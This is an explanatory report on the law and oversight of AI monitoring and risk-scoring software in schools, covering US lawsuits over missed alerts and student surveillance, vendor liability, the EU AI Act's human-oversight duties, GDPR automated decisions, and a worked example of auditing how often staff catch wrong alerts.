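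The court's order of 30 June 2023 concerned the school defendants' motion to dismiss part of the case. A ruling on such a motion decides only whether a claim may go forward, so even a complete win for the parents would not have shown that anyone was negligent. The press does not appear to have reported the outcome for each defendant. The case shows how many parties a family may hold responsible for one unheeded essay, but it sets no precedent on whether a vendor is liable for a missed alert.

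Many families never sue. Another Oklahoma mother, whose son died in 2023 after bullying that she had reported, told The Frontier that because of school districts' legal protections, lawyers did not think she had a viable case.

### Massachusetts and Ohio

A Massachusetts school received a warning far clearer than most alerts. In May 2018, the girlfriend of 16-year-old Jacob Goyette told a school social worker, Martha Frost, that he was drinking at school and might hurt himself. He reminded her of another student who had recently died by suicide. Frost promised to contact Jacob's parents and met with him, but she never passed on the warning. He killed himself at home six weeks later. The girlfriend said she would have told his parents herself if Frost had not promised to do it.

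As CommonWealth Beacon reports, the state's Appeals Court ruled in 2023 that the district was immune. Under Massachusetts law, immunity applies unless a public employee's own intervention caused the harm. The judges attributed Jacob's death to his state of mind and described Frost's broken promise as at most a negligent omission. They said the argument for a special relationship between public schools and students "may have some force", but they did not have to decide it because the district was immune. In a 2018 case against MIT, the state's highest court said that a university may in some circumstances have a duty to prevent a student's suicide. MIT is private and could not claim this immunity.

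Krent's argument would have favoured Jacob's family on two points, because Frost had a specific warning and the girlfriend had relied on Frost's promise. Neither was enough in Massachusetts, where the courts asked who had caused the danger, so showing that phoning the parents was a ministerial act would not have helped the family. A family complaining that staff left an alert unread would face the same obstacle in that state.

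The Ohio case, Soler v. Cleveland Metropolitan School District, concerns school software more directly. Yaniel Rivera, an autistic 11-year-old, died by suicide at home in March 2022. His father said Yaniel had watched obscene and harmful videos on a school device, although the district's policy described measures to filter such material. The trial court let the case proceed, but Court News Ohio's *Eighth District* reports that an appeals court reversed that decision in 2025 and sent the case back for further proceedings.

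Ohio law makes public bodies liable for negligence on their property that is due to "physical defects". The judges held that a failure to monitor filtering software is not in itself a physical defect. They also held that the injury, as well as the negligence, must happen on school property, and Yaniel died at home. Both rulings would make it hard to sue an Ohio district under this law over a missed alert, since the fault would again lie in software or its supervision and most suicides happen away from school. The judges did not decide whether the district had been negligent.

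Individual staff can be in a weaker legal position than their employer. In 2020, a federal appeals court let a suit proceed against a principal and an assistant principal in Cincinnati after the suicide of a boy named Gabriel Taye. Ohio law protects public employees from claims of negligence but not recklessness. According to Education Week's *Federal Appeals Court Lets Lawsuit Proceed Against Educators in Student’s Suicide* (2020), his parents alleged that the assistant principal stood over Taye as he lay unconscious after an attack and did not call 911, although district policy required it. They also alleged that nobody told his mother about the attack. A counsellor who reads a suicide plan and deliberately ignores it might have done something comparable, unlike one who misjudges an ambiguous message.

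### What fear of liability does to an override

These rulings suggest that a district's risk of paying damages for a wrong override is low in some states. Staff may still fear being sued, because a lawsuit is stressful even for a defendant who wins, and few counsellors know their state's immunity law. Krent's article could add to that fear if a district's lawyers summarise it as a rule that staff must never ignore an alert.

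In the earlier example, a flag that was right 14 per cent of the time fell short of the 17 per cent threshold for a police visit. If the district fears a lawsuit as much as it fears the harm, a missed case counts double and the threshold falls to 9 per cent. The flag then seems to justify the visit, although the student is no more likely to be in danger.

The fear of liability also applies mainly to students the software has flagged. If courts accepted that a district is not liable when no alert appears, a counsellor who spent her afternoon on alerts would have better legal protection than one who spent it looking for quiet students the software had missed. Liability could then encourage both kinds of automation bias, since staff would follow doubtful flags and be too reassured when no flag appeared.

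Krent's advice on records can make this worse if staff have to justify only their disagreements. They would then need to write an explanation, which a lawyer might later read out in court, to close an alert but not to call the police. A district could avoid this by asking staff to write one or two sentences on every serious alert, whatever they decide. A note such as "Spoke to student and drama teacher, line is from the play, no other concerns" takes a few seconds to write and is good evidence of reasonable care.

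Too little liability can also be dangerous. After the Massachusetts ruling, the family's lawyer said that immunity would lead to more neglect, and he may be right about staff who have no other reason to follow up a warning. No study seems to have examined how fear of lawsuits, or protection from them, changes what school staff do with alerts.

### The Lawrence students' lawsuit

Students who object to monitoring rely mostly on the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches. Because these are federal rights, a state's immunity law generally does not protect a district from such claims. Qualified immunity can protect individual officials from damages unless they violated clearly established rights, but it does not protect the district.

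Nine current and former high school students sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, on 1 August 2025, according to FindLaw. Some were student journalists who said the district was illegally searching their files. Gaggle, the monitoring software, could open anything in the district's Google Workspace and remove anything it flagged as a safety risk. A student reporter's files could include notes from a source or an unpublished article about the school.

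Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled on several early motions in spring 2026, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She removed the school board from the case because it was not legally separate from the district. Two Lawrence High School administrators, for whom the district had claimed qualified immunity, are also no longer defendants. Students who had graduated lost their claims because the district no longer monitored them. The First and Fourth Amendment claims against the district continue.

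The district had meanwhile replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product, without an announcement or a board vote. It argued that the change should end the lawsuit. Vratil disagreed, writing that the district had not otherwise "ceased or altered" the conduct the students were challenging. A district therefore cannot count on a switch of vendors to end a challenge to its monitoring.

The students have already won their dispute over public records. They had requested documents about Gaggle and the change of vendor, and the district wanted almost $13,000 to process the requests. In June 2026, Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith when it failed to respond on time. On 27 July she ordered it to pay $112,425 in legal fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees*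 (2026). The main lawsuit was still under way at that point.

Vratil's spring ruling did not decide whether the monitoring is constitutional. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has allowed schools to search a student's belongings without a warrant if they have reasonable grounds, such as a teacher's report of smoking in the toilets. Gaggle scanned every student's files, whether or not there were grounds to suspect that student. The Court has also allowed some drug testing without individual suspicion, weighing how intrusive the tests were and how well they addressed the problem. A district could argue that suicide is a more urgent problem than drugs. The students could reply that a urine test reveals far less than years of private writing, and that nobody has shown how well the software works. Validation studies could therefore matter as much in this case as in a lawsuit over a missed alert.

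### Merrill v. Marana

In Arizona, the Marana district suspended a sophomore, called N.M. in court papers, over a deleted message that he had told nobody about. He was at home with his mother when he typed a complaint about his grade on a school laptop, followed by "Gang gimme a better grade or I shoot up da skool homie". Gaggle raised the alert. FOX 10 Phoenix reports that his parents are suing under the First Amendment and the Fourteenth, which guarantees fair procedures. The defendants are the district and five people in their individual capacity.

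The main dispute is whether writing on a school account counts as speech at school. Schools have more power to punish speech on campus, especially if it is likely to cause serious disruption. The Supreme Court held in Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L. (2021) that they have less power over what students say elsewhere, though they can still punish some threats. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a civil liberties group, filed a brief supporting the family and opposing any rule that would treat everything on a school device or account as on-campus speech, whatever the time or place. Under such a rule, a student who depends on a school laptop would have less freedom of speech at home than a classmate whose parents can afford another computer.

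Marana had told families that it scans all student email and may discipline students over what it finds. Gaggle says its web monitoring captures drafts and unsent content. The family signed an agreement for the laptop but says the extent of the monitoring was not clear. But consent to a search does not necessarily give a school the power to punish a student for whatever the search reveals.

One precedent in the same federal circuit could help the district. In McNeil v. Sherwood School District (2019), the appeals court upheld a student's expulsion over a list of people he wanted to kill, which he had written at home in a private journal and shown to nobody before his mother found it. But that list named classmates, and the student had access to guns, whereas N.M. typed a joke about a grade in front of his mother and erased it. The legal outcome probably depends on how much the school learned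 about N.M. before suspending him, so its response to the alert matters more than the alert.

The district's motion to dismiss was pending when the foundation filed its brief in October 2025, and no ruling seems to have been reported since. If the family wins, schools will have to distinguish between checking on a student and punishing one. Marana could have called N.M. and his mother the same evening to ask about the message, without suspending him. A call like that is also good protection against a negligence claim, since it shows the school took the possible threat seriously.

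### When the vendor is at fault

A vendor can fail a student by missing a message, sending an alert late or having a reviewer wrongly dismiss an important alert. Krent and colleagues expect that the district would usually not be liable for such a mistake, because courts would probably treat the vendor as an independent contractor. Although the district controls who receives alerts and how staff respond, the vendor controls the algorithm.

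A district may still be liable if it chose, instructed or supervised the vendor carelessly and this caused the harm. Some duties are also so important that a school remains responsible after hiring someone else to carry them out. In Carabba v. Anacortes School District (1967), Washington's highest court applied that principle to a wrestling match in which an illegal hold paralysed a student while an outside referee was distracted. A federal court in Nevada later declined to follow the decision. Krent and colleagues think most courts would agree with the Nevada court on monitoring, which would leave the vendor as the main party for a family to sue.

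The contract governs claims between the vendor and the district. If the vendor promised to phone within minutes of an alert about imminent danger and did not, the district may have a claim for breach. But software contracts often cap damages and disclaim any promise that the product will work for a particular purpose. Parents have not signed the contract, so its limits usually do not bind them, but they may not be able to enforce its promises either.

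In a negligence claim, the family would first have to show that the vendor owed the student a duty of care. American courts often follow the principle that a company serving one party can owe a duty to another whom the service is meant to protect, particularly if someone relied on the service or the company made the danger worse. A vendor that promises trained reviewers at all hours has taken on more responsibility than a vendor that only sends automated emails. The family would then have to show that an alert would have reached the school in time and that staff would have acted on it, so evidence that the school ignored the vendor's other alerts would help the vendor.

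Product liability concerns the software's design and raises the question of whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most claims against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide to proceed, including one under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as a novel case on what counts as a design defect in consumer AI. The North Carolina family's suit against Google also rests partly on defective design.

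The chatbot case is only partly comparable, because the Florida family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged their child, whereas monitoring software is accused of failing to warn of a danger that already existed. Any threshold for alerts would also draw complaints, from parents after a death that it was too high and from a student arrested over a joke that it was too low. A family might do better to focus on a fault with no offsetting benefit, such as an alert that the server failed to send, or on advertising. If a vendor claims to have saved hundreds of lives and cannot support the number, a court can find the claim misleading without deciding on the right threshold.

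### Who can be sued, and for what

| Possible defendant | Claim | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| School district, after a missed or ignored alert | Negligence, if the state recognises a duty and allows the claim | Governmental immunity; no duty away from school; the student would probably have died anyway |
| School district, after making a danger worse | Violation of constitutional rights, as in Armijo | The school did not increase the danger |
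| School district, over monitoring or punishment | Violation of speech, search or fair-procedure rights, as in Lawrence and Marana | The search was reasonable; the student consented; the speech counted as on-campus or threatening |
| School board | The same claims as against the district | It may not be a separate legal body, as in Lawrence |
| Counsellor, teacher or administrator | Negligence or recklessness after a death; violation of a flagged student's rights | State immunity, often lost for reckless conduct; qualified immunity against constitutional claims for damages |
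| Vendor, sued by a family | Negligence, defective design or deceptive advertising | No duty to the student; the software is not a product; the school would not have acted on an alert |
| Vendor, sued by a district | Breach of contract | Caps on damages and disclaimers; the district set the software up wrongly |

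## Laws, professional standards and audits: what human oversight requires

Rules on human oversight apply when a vendor designs the software and a school decides who will read its output, whereas courts usually judge a school's response after something has gone wrong. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. It covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems and companies anywhere that sell them there. An American vendor with customers in Ireland may therefore have duties under the Act, though a school district in Kansas does not.

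### What vendors and schools must do

The oversight rules apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 concerns design and binds the *provider*, usually the vendor. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
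- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build these measures into the software or specify them for the school to carry out. For a dropout score, that could mean showing the margin of error and how often similar scores have been right, and giving staff a simple way to record disagreement. Clear instructions are not enough if the numbers are inaccurate, as Wisconsin's were.

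Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. Staff must be able to "remain aware" of it, which is a weaker requirement than resisting it. A vendor might try to comply with a training video and a line of text beside each score. Awareness may also do little for students whom the software never flags, since teaching people about such errors did not reduce the number of events they missed in Skitka's flight simulation. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a vendor cannot control whether a counsellor reads an alert at her desk or between two appointments.

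The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the school's duties as the *deployer*, the organisation using the system. The school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend use of the system. It must also tell people when the system is used to help make decisions about them.

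These duties address problems that a warning about automation bias would not. SchoolAI's settings allow a subject teacher to receive alerts about self-harm, but that teacher may have neither the training nor the authority to respond. A counsellor with 360 students could reasonably ask whether she has the necessary support, although the Act sets no maximum caseload.

The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened a broader duty to train staff. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. Article 26 still requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems, so whether it covers a school product depends on whether that product counts as high-risk.

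### Whether a dropout score is high-risk

*The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026) lists the four high-risk uses in education from Annex III of the Act, none of which mentions dropout: deciding on admission or assigning students to institutions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student will receive or be able to access, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests.

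The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) provides the closest guidance. It classifies learning analytics platforms, which track students' engagement and progress and inform teachers, as not high-risk because they generally make no final decision about a student's path. An early warning system that only suggests whom a counsellor should talk to seems similar. But the draft classifies software as high-risk if it assigns students to particular courses, judges whether they are ready for the next stage, or recommends a placement for students with special educational needs. A dropout score that a vendor sells for deciding who moves to a vocational track would therefore probably be high-risk.

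According to the European Commission, letting a person make the final decision does not change a system's classification, and a vendor cannot escape the rules simply by requiring human involvement. The Act exempts some systems within the listed uses, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but never systems that profile people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of someone's life, as a dropout score does.

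The rules can thus cover a calculation in one school but not the same calculation in another. A school that buys an analytics dashboard and begins to use it to place students may take on the vendor's duties, because Article 25 of the Act treats anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk as its provider.

### Suicide monitoring and the ban on emotion recognition

Suicide-risk monitoring fits the four uses even less well. The European Commission's page of examples, *Education and vocational training*, discusses software that watches students in cafeterias and hallways and alerts staff to bullying. The Commission places this software outside the category on tests because its purpose is not academic. The examples do not include software that scans documents for suicidal language, but its purpose is similar.

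The Act also bans AI that infers emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from *biometric data*, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking, and Limante applies that definition to the ban. The words a student types are not biometric data, although the Commission's draft treats keystroke patterns as biometric. Software that flags a student as possibly suicidal therefore falls outside the ban if it relies only on what she writes, such as "I don't want to be here any more". Software that infers despair from halting typing or a webcam image is banned unless the exception applies.

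This distinction is open to criticism because a private essay can reveal far more about a student than her face does. The ban refers to inferring emotions and does not mention biometric data, so a court could read it more broadly than the Commission does.

Under the draft guidelines, a webcam system that qualified for the medical or safety exception could still be high-risk and need human oversight. Under the same guidelines, an AI companion that only exchanges text is not specifically high-risk, but one that infers emotions from voice or video calls may be. A product like Alongside's llama could therefore become high-risk if its maker added a voice feature to detect distress.

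On this reading, software that sorts applicants for a course is subject to strict oversight duties, but software whose alert can bring the police to a child's home may be subject to none. Some of this alert software might still fall under another entry in Annex III, which covers systems that set priorities for sending out police and other emergency services. That could describe a product that ranks its own alerts and forwards them to the police. The vendor would presumably argue that the entry doesn't apply because the police set their own priorities.

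Some attempts to predict which students might commit a crime could be illegal in the EU. Limante's list of prohibited practices includes assessments of a person's crime risk based solely on profiling or personal characteristics.

The bans on emotion inference and crime prediction have applied since February 2025, but Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

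According to a law firm's update in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, systems already in service by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. The firm considers it unclear whether the delay applies to public authorities, which include many schools.

### When following a score makes it a decision

Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already attaches consequences to deference. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. After an EU Court of Justice ruling on credit scores, a school cannot assume that it is safe just because a counsellor makes the final decision.

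On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision, but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the agency would deny having decided anything and the bank could not explain how the agency had arrived at the score.

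Applied to a school, the ruling would make a vendor's dropout score an automated decision if staff drew strongly on it and the result significantly affected the student. An invitation to tutoring would probably not be significant enough, but exclusion from a course might be. The decision would then need a basis in law, a contract or the student's explicit consent. If the basis were a contract or consent, the student could ask for a person to intervene and could contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to health data, which may include a score for suicide risk. The case was about credit, so applying it to schools is an inference, but the Commission's draft guidelines note that education systems may lead to automated decisions under Article 22.

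The judges did not say how often a recipient must follow a score to draw strongly on it. The rate alone would be a poor test, because a counsellor who talks to each student and usually finds a reason for concern may follow 95 per cent of flags, as may one who asks nobody anything. The second counsellor acts much more like the bank, so a school would need to record what staff checked as well as what they decided.

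### When a screening tool is a medical device

In both the EU and the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended to diagnose, prevent, monitor, predict or treat disease in people. A questionnaire that its maker sells as a test for depression probably qualifies, but a dropout score does not, because leaving school is not a disease. Content monitoring is harder to classify. A vendor that promises to flag worrying text for school staff can say it sells a safety tool, but one that claims to predict suicide attempts in students with depression comes much closer to making a medical claim.

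Classification as a medical device can also bring a tool back under the AI Act. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists medical devices among the regulated products whose AI can be high-risk. The AI is generally high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale, as EU law requires for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A suicide-risk tool could therefore need human oversight from August 2028 even if the Act's education list does not cover it.

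American law defines a device in similar terms, including products intended for the diagnosis or prevention of disease. Since 2016, it has exempted some software that supports the decisions of health professionals, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. A school product would have trouble meeting those conditions, because a principal is not a health professional and a counsellor cannot see why a proprietary model such as Alongside's flagged a sentence. However, a product that does not qualify for the exemption is a device only if it has a medical purpose.

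Both systems give vendors a reason to make modest claims in the documents that define a product's purpose. A school that reads "helps save lives" on a vendor's website should therefore ask whether the vendor has made the same claim to a medical regulator, which would ask for evidence.

### Privacy, disability and AI laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law corresponding to Article 14, but older laws on student records, surveys and disability require human judgment at certain points.

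The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents the right to see their child's education records and ask the school to correct inaccurate or misleading ones. These rights could cover an alert if the school keeps it in those records. Schools generally need consent to disclose records to outsiders, but they can share them without consent in an emergency if they identify an "articulable and significant threat" to someone's health or safety. They must then record the threat and whom they told.

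That exception is meant for cases where somebody has considered the circumstances. If a school's software forwards every weekend alert to the police, it is hard to see who has identified the threat in a particular student's message. FERPA would not stop a counsellor from calling the police about a goodbye note, but it is a good reason for a school not to automate the call. Parents cannot sue a school directly for violating FERPA, so they would have to complain to the Department of Education.

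A second privacy law, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment, covers surveys that ask about sensitive matters such as mental health problems. The school must get consent or give parents notice and a chance to opt out, depending on who pays for the survey and whether students have to take part. These rules matter more for screening questionnaires than for software that reads what students have already written. Schools sometimes cite a third law, the Children's Internet Protection Act, as their reason for monitoring. That law requires schools that receive certain federal discounts to monitor minors' online activity, but it states that it does not require them to track the internet use of identifiable people.

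Disability law limits how far a school can rely on a risk score. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a school must look for children who may need special education and evaluate them individually. It may not use any single measure as the sole criterion for deciding whether a child has a disability. A high risk score can therefore prompt an evaluation but cannot replace one. Before removing a student with a disability for more than ten days in a row over something he wrote, a school must also consider whether the disability caused the behaviour. An assistant principal who suspends a boy with diagnosed depression over a message about self-harm could break these rules even if the alert was right.

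Two state laws of 2025 deal more directly with AI and mental health. One of them, Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, forbids public schools to use AI to perform the mental health duties of school counsellors, psychologists and social workers. The law probably still allows an alert that a counsellor then assesses, because the software has not taken over the assessment. It is less clear whether the law allows a chatbot that rates a student's suicide risk and works through a safety plan with her, as Alongside's does.

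Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions. Licensed professionals must review and approve any treatment plan AI drafts, and they cannot use AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states. Unlike the EU's ban, the rule on detecting emotions does not depend on biometric data. But the act covers therapy by licensed professionals, so it may not apply to an assistant principal who reads a monitoring alert. Neither state's law sets a standard for how carefully a person must review an alert.

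### What the professions expect

NBCC published a newsletter article on AI alerts in September 2025, with a notice that its opinions may not reflect the organisation's own. The article urges counsellors to press for transparency and proper follow-up, and to combine AI with in-person assessment. It also reports that AI tools are 72 to 93 per cent effective at identifying suicide risk. It credits this figure to the National Library of Medicine, but it comes from a 2025 review by Sherekar and Mehta. The figure concerns social media and health records, so counsellors would be badly misled if they took it for the share of school alerts that are correct.

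Formal codes of ethics are more useful, although they were not written with monitoring software in mind. The American School Counselor Association's 2022 standards warn that a low result in a risk assessment does not rule out danger, because students may play down their thoughts. The same applies when a student tells a chatbot that it has misunderstood her.

In its 2020 principles, the National Association of School Psychologists says that psychologists who use computer programs to score or interpret assessments should choose programs that meet professional standards for accuracy and validity, and should use their own judgment about whether the findings fit the student. A psychologist can judge whether a monitoring alert fits by talking to the student. Choosing a monitoring product that meets the standards is much harder, because none in use appears to have been independently validated, and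 the district usually makes the choice.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He found that people follow wrong advice, override good advice and fail to tell the two apart, so a policy that relies on them gives false reassurance. Green writes that such policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing the tools (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025).

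The policies can also shift blame onto staff. Suppose a vendor sets the alert threshold so low that six alerts in seven are false. A counsellor correctly dismisses forty false alerts and then dismisses a true one. The inquiry will find her name beside the decision, although the vendor chose the threshold and the district set her workload. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a similar warning from medicine that doctors and even patients may be blamed for the failures of opaque software.

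Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to present evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it in the way proposed. A democratically accountable body would then review the agency's case. For a school district, that might mean publishing the evidence and holding a board vote, which Lawrence did not do when it replaced Gaggle.

Evidence from Allegheny County partly counters Green's argument, since hotline screeners who had heard the caller's account were less likely to follow scores when they were wrong. The argument therefore applies most strongly to a vendor's reviewer who sees one screenshot, and less to a counsellor who can find the student and talk to her.

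Defenders of the AI Act can also point out that high-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management as well as human oversight. This is a fair defence of the Act for systems that sort applicants, but it does not apply to suicide monitoring products if they fall outside the high-risk group.

Kandikatla and Radeljić would keep human oversight but match its form to the risk. A person would approve individual outputs where an error could do serious harm, and would only watch for anomalies where the risk is low. They accept that adding a person does not by itself settle who is responsible. They support their framework with worked examples and do not measure how many errors overseers catch, so they do not answer Green's main objection.

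People still disagree about what to do before good evidence exists. Waiting for that evidence would spare students some needless police visits and suspensions, but it could leave a student like the one in Neosho unnoticed. A district that does not wait should at least find out whether its own staff catch errors.

### How to audit staff decisions

Tests of human oversight have no accepted pass mark. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. A district can still measure several things if it knows how each measure can mislead.

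| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Staff who never disagree with the software, or who dismiss nearly everything | It does not show whether the overrides were right |
| Response time | Alerts that nobody opened, and closures too fast for anyone to have read the text | A good average can hide a few long delays |
| Recorded reasons | Whether staff looked beyond the alert | Staff may write the reason after deciding on other grounds |
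| Follow-up of unflagged students | Students whom both the software and the staff missed | The school may never learn of some of them |
| Constructed test cases | How many wrong flags staff catch | Staff may be more careful if they know it is a test |

Suppose a district gives its staff 40 invented alerts, of which 20 are right and 20 are wrong. Each wrong alert comes with information that a careful reader could use to recognise the error, such as a class assignment that explains the text. The staff respond as follows:

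| | Followed | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong flags | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 32 | 8 | 40 |

Staff agreed with the system in 32 of 40 cases, or 80 per cent. Of the eight flags they overrode, six were errors and two were for students who needed help. Staff therefore caught only 30 per cent of the system's 20 errors, and their review raised the share of correct flags only slightly, from 50 per cent (20 of 40) to 56 per cent (18 of 32). A vendor could still present the agreement rate as proof that professionals trust the product, and a district could present the eight overrides as proof that staff think for themselves.

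The agreement rate could not have revealed this. If staff follow 32 flags in total and *c* of them are correct, then

wrong flags caught = 20 − (32 − *c*) = *c* − 12.

Since *c* can be anything from 12 to 20, staff with an agreement rate of 80 per cent could have caught no errors and dismissed eight students who needed help, or caught eight errors and dismissed no students who needed help.

A better summary is the difference between the two rates of following:

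discrimination = 18/20 − 14/20 = 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

A value of 1 means that staff followed every correct flag and no wrong one, and 0 means that they followed both kinds equally often. This group's 0.20 may overstate how well staff told correct flags from wrong ones, because staff who overrode eight of the 40 alerts at random would catch six or more errors about 12 per cent of the time. With only 20 wrong flags, the true rate of catching errors could plausibly lie between about 15 and 52 per cent. The district would need more cases before it drew conclusions about a whole team, let alone about one counsellor.

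Real alerts would also contain a different mix of correct and wrong flags. If one flag in seven is correct, 140 alerts include 20 correct flags and 120 wrong ones. Staff who behaved as before would follow 18 of the correct flags and 84 of the wrong ones, so their agreement rate would fall from 80 to 73 per cent. Two schools can therefore have different override rates even if their staff are equally good at spotting errors.

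The auditor also has to define what counts as following a flag. A private conversation may be a sensible response to an alert that turns out to be wrong, but calling the police may not be. Scoring these responses separately would avoid penalising staff for caution. The exercise should run apart from the live system so that staff don't contact real parents about fictional students. It should also include some students whom teachers are worried about but the software has not flagged, because a test containing only alerts cannot detect omission errors.

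Response times come from the live log. It helps to measure separately how long the software took to raise the alert, how long staff took to open it, and how long it took someone to reach the student. The district needs to ask about individual delays as well as the median, because if staff open 19 alerts within five minutes and one after 60 hours, the median is still five minutes or less. If staff record a reason for their decision on each serious alert, whichever way they decide, an auditor can see whether they spoke to the student, a teacher or nobody.

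Tracking students' outcomes over a longer period conflicts with protecting their privacy. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for a study that checks a year later which students came to harm. But a district that keeps every alert for years builds up an archive of sensitive student writing, and Vancouver's records show how easily that can leak. For most audits, a district could keep only the time, severity label, staff decision and a coded identity, but without the student's own words nobody could recheck whether the software had classified the text correctly.

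An audit should also compare groups of students, because an average can hide a group whose false alarms staff rarely catch. This requires data such as ethnicity or health, which European law protects strictly. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias, and it now covers organisations that use AI systems as well as those that make them. The use must be exceptional and strictly necessary. A school with only a few students in a group would still learn little from its own records and would have to pool its results with other schools.
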